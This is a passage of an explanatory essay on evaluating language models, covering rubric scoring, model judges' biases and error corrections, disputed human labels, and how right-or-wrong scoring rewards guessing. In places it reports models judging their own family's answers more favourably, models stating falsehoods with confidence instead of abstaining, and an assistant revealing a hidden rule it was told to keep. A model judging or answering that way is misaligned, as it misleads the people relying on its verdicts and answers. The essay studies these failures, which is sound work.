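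Agnoli and colleagues used both claim checking and rubrics on the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7 per cent of the statements with citations. Against HealthBench's rubrics, the summaries earned 38.2 per cent of the available points, with 54.2 per cent for accuracy and 21.6 per cent for completeness. How well the cited pages supported a summary was unrelated to its accuracy on the rubric, so neither score can replace the other. A page can support a statement and be wrong, and a true statement can cite the wrong page.

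### How reliably models verify criteria

HealthBench's replies are fairly short, but evaluators also use rubrics for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. The grader may then have to search a very long record. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion. The outputs included research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, and records of coding work, which averaged 49,400. Two groups of people labelled each pair independently. They agreed on 90.4 per cent of the pairs and resolved the rest by going back to the evidence.

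They scored 18 models by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, for which guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

So the best models are about as reliable as the annotators, and newer models may be better. The remaining errors were mainly of two types. Graders sometimes accepted partial evidence as full compliance, and sometimes added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one case, the criterion was that an assistant should not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant rightly refused to disclose a password-like key but revealed the secret rule that forbade it, and the grader passed the response because the assistant had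 refused.

On average, the errors of three of the strongest models overlapped by only 16 per cent for research reports and 21 per cent for coding, so replacing one grader with another of equal accuracy can change which answers pass. Asking about four or five criteria at once saved money but lowered accuracy on coding records for every model tested, often by more than 10 points. Taking a majority vote over several runs helped, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

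The effect of these errors depends on how the verdicts are combined. When verdicts are summed, some errors cancel out. Under an all-or-nothing rule such as FrontierCode's blockers, a single wrong verdict can fail a patch that meets every criterion.

Peng and colleagues removed the criteria that were ambiguous or called for a subjective preference, about 6 per cent of them. This was necessary for reliable labels, but it means their results apply only to criteria with a clear answer.

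### What the total leaves out

Many good qualities of a text depend on the whole text. A reply can meet the criterion "lists warning signs" by putting them in the last line of 600 words, where a worried parent may never see them. A string of disconnected sentences could meet every criterion about content. A rubric can include "puts the urgent advice first" or "is well organised", but "is well organised" is the kind of broad judgement that the rubric was supposed to replace. A rubric also gives no credit for useful ideas that its writer didn't think of.

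Rubrics also tend to reward length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 equally weighted criteria. Physicians wrote replies to 285 of the cases, and other physicians judged that these replies met 34 per cent of the criteria on average. Eleven language models met between 40 and 52 per cent. Different graders marked the two groups, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a low score doesn't have to mean bad medicine, because a doctor may leave out most of the 30 points if the patient doesn't need them.

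Zheng, Li and colleagues were more worried about replies that collect scattered points and miss the essentials. They therefore give no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria, 10 being the physicians' average. A reply that meets s criteria, where s is at least 10, scores (s − 9) / 21. This lowered the models' scores to between 18 and 33 per cent. But the score depends only on how many criteria a reply meets, so a reply that meets ten minor ones still earns credit. The rule also favours uneven models. A model that meets 9 criteria in every case scores 0, while one that meets 18 in half the cases and none in the others scores 21 per cent, although both meet 30 per cent of the criteria overall.

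Defenders of rubrics reply that every other grading method also has standards, but they are hidden. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) argues that written criteria make judgements transparent and reproducible. Written criteria also give critics something specific to dispute. *GAPS* (2025), for instance, objects that HealthBench's physicians chose the weights without a transparent reason for ranking one point above another, and proposes deriving criteria from clinical guidelines instead. Physicians are now marking each criterion in EvidenceAgentBench "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure", though its first version still uses the author's draft criteria.

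This seems to me the best argument for rubrics, and the antibiotics example supports it.

A reader who thinks −8 points is too lenient for bad medical advice can change it to −15, which lowers reply B's score to 0 and leaves reply A's at 0.47. Readers can do this only if the evaluators publish the verdict on each criterion along with the total.

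## Language models and people as graders

A rubric still needs a grader to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Evaluators increasingly use a judge, a language model that grades without a reference answer. Judges make mistakes, even though their verdicts look like marks from an answer key, so the meaning of their scores depends on which mistakes they make and how often.

### Setting up a judge

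The evaluator writes a prompt containing instructions, the user's request and the answer, and asks for a verdict in a format that a script can read. Three set-ups are common, shown here for the question about dense bread.

| Set-up | Question to the judge | Possible verdicts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | How helpful is this answer? | 1 to 7 | Average score |
| Comparison | Which of these two answers is better? | A, B or tie | Win rate |
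| Yes-or-no verdict | Does this answer give a likely cause? | Yes or no | Share of answers accepted |

A yes-or-no judge is a binary classifier, with a sensitivity (the share of good answers it accepts) and a specificity (the share of bad answers it rejects). A judge that compares two answers, without ties, is also a binary classifier if "positive" means that people prefer answer A. Youden's J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts everything or guesses at random.

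When a judge scores answers individually, its scores need other measures, such as bias and mean absolute error. Bias is the average signed difference between the judge's scores and human ratings, and mean absolute error is the average size of those differences, ignoring sign. If people rate two answers 4 and the judge gives them 3 and 5, the differences are -1 and +1, so the bias is 0 and the mean absolute error is 1.

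*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) summarises the existing surveys of language models as judges. One common scheme divides the subject into what to judge, how to judge it and how to assess the judge. The surveys also list biases, such as favouring long answers, and group the remedies into better prompts, better-trained judges and ways of combining several verdicts. Researchers usually assess a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, using accuracy, correlation or Cohen's κ (agreement corrected for chance). The summary mentions no method for correcting a reported score once the judge's error rates are known.

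They focus on the meta-judge, a model that checks other judges' verdicts. In one study they describe, training with a meta-judge raised a model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent. But AlpacaEval 2's win rates also come from a language model, so this is weaker evidence of improvement than a human comparison would be.

### Position, length and family

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured the biases of twelve judges, mostly models from 2024 and 2025. Human annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The judges then compared the same pairs twice, with the answers reversed the second time.

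| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | First position won both times | Second position won both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.1% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% |
| Average of all twelve | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% |

Qwen3 32B shows almost no bias towards either position, yet about a third of its verdicts changed when the order of the answers was swapped, mostly between a winner and a tie. This resembles the multiple-choice results, where a model with no bias towards a particular letter could still change its answer when the options were reordered. Averaging the verdicts from both orders removes a consistent position bias, but it requires twice as many judgments and doesn't make an inconsistent judge reliable.

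Language model judges chose the longer answer in 64.9 per cent of comparisons, and people chose it in 60.2 per cent. The human figure matters because longer answers are sometimes better. For overall quality, judges and people differed by 0.2 points when the two answers were similar in length. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one more often than people did, by 9.1 points. Long answers also differ from short ones in content, so length may not be the only cause.

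In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured that model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points more than expected from the comparison with people and unrelated judges. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness and smallest for safety.

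The judges also declared too few ties. Annotators marked 94.6 per cent of the safety comparisons as ties, but on safety in Yoruba three judges almost always picked a winner and reached only 6 per cent accuracy. Across all criteria, always giving the most common human label would have been right 66.0 per cent of the time, and only one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better (68.8 per cent). Nine judges beat this constant answer on macro-F1, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

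Combining judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. The five best judges agreed with one another more (κ = 0.46) than with people (κ = 0.28), and in 8.9 per cent of comparisons all five agreed on a verdict that differed from the human label. Their majority vote had a macro-F1 of 48.9, above the five judges' average of 46.4 but slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 49.4.

A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a verdict is right. When a model judge disagreed with the human label, readers who saw only the judge's explanation could infer the judge's verdict 87 per cent of the time and the human label 2 per cent. But each comparison had only one human label, so some of the verdicts that differed from it may have been reasonable.

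### Prompts, scales and models

Teams that use language models as judges may choose different models, prompts and scales. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested how much these choices matter, using ten recent models. For ratings, they combined the models with three levels of prompt detail and four scales, making 120 designs. They had each design rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity, then converted all the scores to a scale from 1 to 7.

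The average rating from a design typically differed from the human average by only 0.11 points. The scale mattered little for sentiment but could shift toxicity ratings by up to 0.93 points. The main cause was a scale from −3 to 3. Judges using it overrated toxicity, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". Detailed prompts reduced the problem.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the choice of model the dominant source of variation. This is true of the direction of the bias, since changing the model reversed it in 83 per cent of comparisons. It is less clear for the size of the bias. For toxicity, changing the scale moved the average rating by 0.19 points and changing the model moved it by 0.15, though the effect of the scale falls to 0.07 without the −3 to 3 scale. No model was best throughout. GLM-5.3, for example, ranked first in four toxicity designs and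 ninth in two others.

The second task was to mark 600 answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect. The graders saw the reference answers, so they only had to check whether each answer matched. Accuracy averaged 96.5 per cent and hardly depended on the prompt or the amount of reasoning. But this figure partly measures agreement among the graders, because whenever at least 90 per cent of the 60 grader designs gave the same verdict, that verdict became the correct label. This rule set the labels for 553 of the 600 answers, and any mistake that nearly all the graders shared would count as correct.

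Graders with similar accuracy differed greatly in leniency, the share of their errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer. Average leniency was 81.3 per cent with the shortest prompt and 52.4 per cent with the longest. The reported score of the model under test is too high by

error rate × (2 × leniency − 1).

A grader with an error rate of 3.5 per cent adds about 2.2 points to a model's score if 81.3 per cent of its errors are lenient, but only 0.2 points if 52.4 per cent are, because the lenient and strict errors nearly cancel out. If one grader made only lenient errors and another only strict ones, both at this rate, their scores for the same answers would differ by 7 points, and reporting only their accuracy would hide the difference.

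Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three models. Averaging three judges' ratings reduced their deviation from human ratings by 35 to 37 per cent. This is compatible with the disappointing results of majority voting in PRIMEAPE, since averaging can cancel opposite biases but can't remove an error that all the judges share.

### Correcting for a faulty judge

If the error rates of a yes-or-no judge are known, an evaluator can work backwards from its verdicts to the true accuracy. If the judge accepts a share p of a model's answers, rearranging the earlier formula for a grader's verdicts gives the true accuracy a:

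a = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. Hu and Zhou urge researchers to borrow this kind of method from diagnostic medicine, though they focus on errors in the reference labels.

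If a judge with the lenient grader's sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.80 from the earlier example reports an accuracy of 0.65, the formula gives a true accuracy of (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, or 0.60. This judge overstates any accuracy below 0.80 and understates any above it. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time would score 50 per cent, and one that is right 95 per cent of the time would score 91 per cent.

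If the judge's error rates are the same for two models, the reported difference between them is the true difference multiplied by J, so the models stay in the right order. But the judge might miss one model's mistakes more often, perhaps because that model's wrong answers are longer or more confident. In this example, the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both models, but its specificity is higher for the second.

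| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 2 minus model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.80 | 0.95 | |
| Reported accuracy | 0.65 | 0.61 | −0.04 |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| Both corrected with model 1's rates | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.06 |

The ranking reverses, and applying the same correction to both models makes the error worse, because the formula divides the false difference by J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same effect with real answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Judged by Mistral Large, it appeared 12.7 points less accurate, and a shared correction increased this false deficit to 33.0 points. Separate corrections gave a deficit of 0.2 points, but with a 95 per cent interval from −63.5 to +52.8.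 The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so its verdicts barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. A large difference rules out a shared correction, which can still be wrong when the difference is small. The lenient and strict graders in the earlier example have the same J, but when the true accuracy was 0.60, the lenient grader gave 0.65 and the strict one 0.50. In Fiedler's mathematics questions, the two J values were statistically compatible and the models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model.

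### Valid estimates from imperfect judges

Evaluators have to estimate a judge's error rates from answers that people have also labelled. A second approach, prediction-powered inference (PPI), uses the same labels without calculating those rates. Suppose a judge accepts 65 per cent of 1,000 answers. On 200 other answers, which people have also labelled, the judge accepts 130 and people accept 120. The judge's acceptance rate there is 5 points too high, so the PPI estimate is 65 − 5, or 60 per cent.

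A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human result and adjusts it only as far as the judge is informative:

estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share on the large set − judge's share on the labelled set).

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ is 0 and is the ordinary PPI estimate when λ is 1. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the value of λ that minimises the variance. They also prove that, in large samples, the PPI estimate varies less than the one from the correction formula. Their variance formulas give these margins for the example, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80.

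| Method | 95% margin | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | ±3.0 points, around 65% | The judge's errors cancel out |
| 200 human labels alone | ±6.8 points | The labelled answers are a random sample |
| Correction formula | ±6.9 points | The judge's error rates are the same on both sets |
| PPI | ±5.4 points | The labelled answers are a random sample |
| PPI++ | ±4.8 points | The labelled answers are a random sample |

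The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the true value of 60 per cent. The correction formula gives a valid interval that is no narrower than the one from the human labels, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts don't improve the estimate here. Even with a million verdicts, the margin would be ±5.6 points because the error rates are uncertain.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats the same number of human labels used directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, even with unlimited judge verdicts and a true accuracy near 50 per cent. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

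They still prefer the correction formula to PPI because evaluators often don't label a random sample. An evaluator might instead collect 100 good and 100 bad answers to study the judge's mistakes. If the judge accepts 115 of them and people accept 100, PPI subtracts 7.5 points instead of 5 and gives 57.5 per cent. The correction formula still gives 60, provided the judge's error rates are the same on these 200 answers as on the answers being evaluated.

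That condition can also fail, as Fiedler's comparison of models shows. With separate human labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true lead of 4.8. It did well in mathematics. Labeling each model separately also doubles the human work in a two-model comparison, which cancels much of the work saved by using a judge.

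In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) assess whether a model is safe enough to release by testing whether its failure rate is below a limit. They keep the chance of passing an unsafe model to a chosen level, such as 5 per cent. Suppose the limit is 25 per cent and the judge flags 90 per cent of failures and 10 per cent of acceptable answers. A model exactly at the limit would have 30 per cent of its answers flagged. With 10,000 judged answers and 100 human-labelled ones, 25 of them failures, the model passes only if the judge flags fewer than about 25 per cent. The cut-off would be about 29 per cent if the judge's error rates were known exactly, so most of the safety margin comes from having so few human labels. Feng and colleagues accept that PPI can detect safe models more often, but they value knowing what kinds of error the judge makes.

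*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same shortage of labels. Its method finds the failure rate and judge error rates that best fit all the data, while keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. By default, this range is a 75 per cent credible interval. A true error rate will sometimes lie outside it and bias the estimates, but the estimates vary less. Their mean squared error was up to about 9 per cent lower than that of comparable methods. A version that separates answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30 per cent, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

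### When the human labels are wrong

All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth. This assumption fails under what Hu and Zhou call an imperfect gold standard, either because humans make errors or because a model such as GPT-4 wrote the reference labels. Suppose 60 per cent of answers are correct and a judge grades every answer correctly, but human labellers independently mislabel 10 per cent of both the correct and the incorrect answers. Measured against these labels, the perfect judge has a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.86. The correction formula then changes the judge's accurate figure of 60 per cent to 58 per cent, the share of answers that the labellers would accept.

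Some of the diagnostic methods that Hu and Zhou cite can adjust for this if researchers know how often the reference standard is wrong. Others use imputation, which fills in missing data statistically. For language models, an evaluator would need to estimate roughly how often the labellers are wrong, perhaps by having specialists recheck a sample, and consider whether the labellers and the model judge make the same mistakes. If both mark a fluent falsehood as correct, their agreement makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

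Papers often give too little information to assess this. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts. They checked whether each paper reported 20 details that others would need to interpret or repeat the evaluation.

| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities rated, such as coherence | 98% |
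| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines given to raters | about 50% |
| Reasons for choosing those qualities | about 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence intervals | 9% |

The median paper reported seven of the 20 details, and no paper reported all of them. The medians were three raters and 170 texts among papers that gave those numbers. No paper used a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many texts a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

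These figures cover only what researchers reported, so some evaluations may have been better than their papers suggest. But Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however inadequate. A paper that said only "three students rated coherence" would get credit for reporting the number of raters, even though it didn't explain what the students understood by coherence.

Mei and colleagues also used language models to classify 9,172 conference papers. Of the papers on long generated texts, 61 per cent included human evaluation in 2023, 66 per cent in 2024 and 43 per cent in 2025. These shares are approximate, because about a fifth of the papers the models selected for closer reading did not qualify. The number of papers with human evaluation rose, but research on long texts grew much faster. Among all the conference papers, the share with human evaluation stayed at about 20 per cent.

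The reduced use of human evaluation would be less of a problem if researchers had first checked their model judges against people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite Yang and colleagues' finding that fewer than 8 per cent of the studies using a model judge explicitly did so.

### When several ratings are defensible

Careful raters can disagree without anyone being wrong. One may find a long answer helpful because it is thorough, while another finds it unhelpful because the main point is hard to find. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating can be correct.

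Disagreement among people limits how often a judge can agree with them. Suppose 70 per cent of qualified people would call an answer helpful and 30 per cent would not. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent. A judge that always gives the majority view agrees with a random person 70 per cent of the time, and no judge can do better. It therefore agrees with people more often than they agree with one another, without judging answers any better than they do. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians was slightly better than the physicians' agreement with one another. For the same reason, this doesn't show that it judges medical answers better than a physician.

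PRIMEAPE contains a possible example of such disagreement. Annotators rated naturalness a tie in 95.1 per cent of the French comparisons and 2.5 per cent of the Hindi ones, although both sets of instructions came from the same 20 English originals. The answers may have differed that much, or the annotators may have had different ideas about when a difference was worth mentioning. With one label per comparison, it is impossible to tell. A judge that detected small differences would agree poorly with the French labels and well with the Hindi ones.

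Guerdan and colleagues separate three sources of variation in ratings: different interpretations of the task, lapses of attention, and having to choose one option when several seem reasonable. Evaluations usually add to the third problem by making raters choose and then treating the majority choice as the correct label. For example, raters might have to label 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. Sixty are clear, and all the raters agree on them. For the other 40, the raters think both labels are reasonable but choose "not toxic" when forced.

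| Judge's view of the 40 unclear comments | Label when forced to choose | Agreement on forced choices | Agreement on all reasonable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels are reasonable | Toxic | 60% | 100% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Not toxic | 100% | 60% |

The usual method would select the second judge, although the first has the same view of every comment as the human raters. Guerdan and colleagues found that this can happen with real systems. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, and the model that common validation methods selected performed 34 per cent worse than the one the researchers selected after accounting for indeterminacy.

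Raters can instead mark every label they consider reasonable, or choose "maybe" when both seem right. Evaluators can then compare the judge's range of answers with the raters' range. This takes more effort, and a rater may still overlook a reasonable label or mark one carelessly, so disagreement won't always reflect a real difference of opinion.

Reporting a single percentage of toxic comments still requires a cut-off. A comment that 40 per cent of people consider toxic counts as toxic with a cut-off of 30 per cent, but not with the 50 per cent cut-off used for Civil Comments, the dataset in Guerdan and colleagues' study. More raters would make the 40 per cent estimate more precise, but someone would still have to choose the cut-off.

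## What a right-or-wrong verdict leaves out: abstention, severity and refusal

Grading answers only as "correct" or "incorrect" loses information, even if the grader never makes a mistake. An abstention, such as "I don't know" or a noncommittal answer, has to count as one or the other, and most benchmarks count it as incorrect. If a correct answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, compared with 0 for abstaining.

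### Charging for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to penalise errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. A model with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × L on average by answering. Setting L = t/(1 − t) makes answering better than abstaining exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so a model with an 80 per cent chance of being right gains 0.20 points on average by answering, and one with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.20.

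Here are two invented models that each receive 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 58 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Abstained | 0 | 37 |
| **Accuracy** | 60% | 58% |
| Share right among questions answered | 60% | 92% |
| Total at t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | 20 | 53 |
| Total at t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | −60 | 43 |
| Total at t = 0.9 (penalty 9) | −300 | 13 |

The two models may differ only in that A guesses on the 37 questions where B abstains. If so, two of those guesses were right and 35 were wrong. The two correct guesses give A its lead on accuracy, but A would fall behind B if the scoring deducted more than 2/35 of a point (about 0.06) for each wrong answer.

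B also gets a higher share of its answered questions right, but that measure can't replace a penalty, because a model that answered one easy question correctly and skipped the other 99 would score 100 per cent. With a penalty of 3, that model would score 1. A model that always abstained would be useless, but its score of 0 would still be higher than A's.

### The argument that accuracy rewards hallucination

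Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong scoring is a main reason why language models still state falsehoods with confidence. They first explain why such errors arise in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They compare generating text with classifying it as valid or an error. Any language model can serve as a classifier if we count a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of errors in what a model writes is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying a set of texts of which half are valid and half are random errors.

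Some facts follow no useful pattern. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can't tell a true birthday from a false one unless it has learned that particular fact. In a simplified setting, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong because these appear many times. The proof of the 20 per cent minimum assumes that the model's probabilities match the training text reasonably well. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would not meet this assumption because it would predict text very badly.

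Later training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. But developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models, and right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for replacing a wrong guess with an abstention. If a method also replaces a few lucky guesses, the score falls. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that more hallucination benchmarks will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

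"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly false answer.

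Ten benchmarks are a small sample, though developers report results on many of them when they release models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of largely the same benchmarks, so it adds little independent evidence about other benchmarks.

### Two models on SimpleQA

A later paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), compares two real models that resemble A and B. The researchers tested both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first as written and then with an instruction saying that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess.

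| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

On the original questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models are told that they should guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. The first comparison therefore partly measured the models' tendency to guess.

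Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in every question, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might say that a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Evaluators can then repeat a test with several penalties and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. Some exams for people, such as India's JEE, already deduct points for wrong answers.

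They also tested how scoring affects a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. This table gives results with and without the method when the prompt doesn't mention scoring. Subtracting the last column from the first gives the figures for wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
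| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method for all four models. A penalty of 1 reverses that decision even if the prompt doesn't mention it, so much of the reversal comes from the penalty itself. With open rubrics, the method helped at every penalty, including 0. But at 0 the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which makes the gain in accuracy less surprising. Without the method, all four models scored below 0 when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

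A few evaluations separate abstentions from errors. SimpleQA's grader uses three labels (correct, incorrect and no answer), although developers often quote only the accuracy. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but calibration error does not separate abstentions from errors. A model that answered every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0 per cent would have perfect calibration.

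### Can a model know when to abstain?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better incentives could not solve the problem. On their account, a language model continues patterns in text and has no internal sign of whether a statement is true. Rewarding abstention might make it abstain more often, but not specifically when its answer would be false. They favour an external system that checks each claim against a structured collection of facts and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. In their experiments, this prevented all false answers, but it depends on somebody having compiled the relevant facts.

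GPT-5-mini's results are evidence against the strong form of this objection. The model was right on 43 per cent of the questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered about another 62 per cent of the test's questions and gained only 5.8 points of accuracy. If its other answers stayed about as accurate as before, it was right on roughly 9 per cent of the questions it had first declined. It must have been able to identify some of the questions it was likely to get wrong, though 43 per cent accuracy on the rest does not show good judgement. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that larger models' confidence matches their accuracy fairly well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

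The same paper describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. These positions can largely be reconciled because they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer, presumably including "I don't know", while OpenAI counts only false statements.

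The dispute is about what causes hallucination and how far training can reduce it. Model B's answers would be more useful than A's for many purposes even if Ackermann and Emanuilov were right about the cause.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a more practical problem with open rubrics: people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A model may follow a stated penalty well in a test and still misjudge what an ordinary user needs. Three labels are also too few for hedged answers such as "probably 1962, but check".

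### Harmless slips and dangerous errors

A fixed penalty treats all errors alike. Suppose two models each answer 95 of 100 questions about medicines correctly. One model's five errors are outdated brand names, and the other's are doses ten times too high. Both have an accuracy of 95 per cent and lose the same number of points under any fixed penalty. If the penalty were instead 1 point for an outdated brand name and 25 for a dangerous dose, the first model would lose 5 points and the second 125.

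The severity of an error also affects when a model should answer. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, the model should answer when its confidence is above 50 per cent. If the penalty is 25, its confidence should be above 25/26, or about 96 per cent. Kalai and colleagues note that overestimating a lift's capacity is much worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. They prefer to state a somewhat arbitrary penalty in the prompt because it is hard to agree on how severe each error is. This makes the scoring rule explicit but doesn't measure severity.

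Medical researchers often rate harm separately from accuracy. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, a review of how people evaluate medical summaries, groups their criteria under seven headings. Bias and harm form one heading, while hallucination and omission have their own. This makes sense because a summary can be dangerous without saying anything false, for example if it leaves out an allergy. Another heading, revision, covers how many changes a text needs to be acceptable. The number of changes is more informative than a pass or fail, but it doesn't measure severity, since a dangerous dose may need fewer corrections than a clumsy paragraph.

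*Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education* separates acceptable from unacceptable refusals and inventions. The study used a language model to answer questions about scripted patient cases, and an intensive-care trainee and a medical education consultant sorted the answers. When the model declined to answer, they checked whether the script lacked the information. When it invented a detail missing from the script, they asked whether the detail was medically reasonable for that patient. An ordinary comparison with the script would have marked every invention as an error, but a plausible detail may do no harm in a simulated case. Refusing to give a blood pressure that the script contains would spoil the exercise.

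The study's main result was still a single number, the proportion of medically appropriate answers. Its raters used their medical knowledge to decide which answers were appropriate, but the final figure doesn't distinguish a mildly odd invention from one that would teach a student something dangerous. HealthBench's weighted criteria can make that distinction, although, as the antibiotics example showed, points earned elsewhere in a reply can offset a serious mistake.

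### Collapsing ratings into "binary accuracy"

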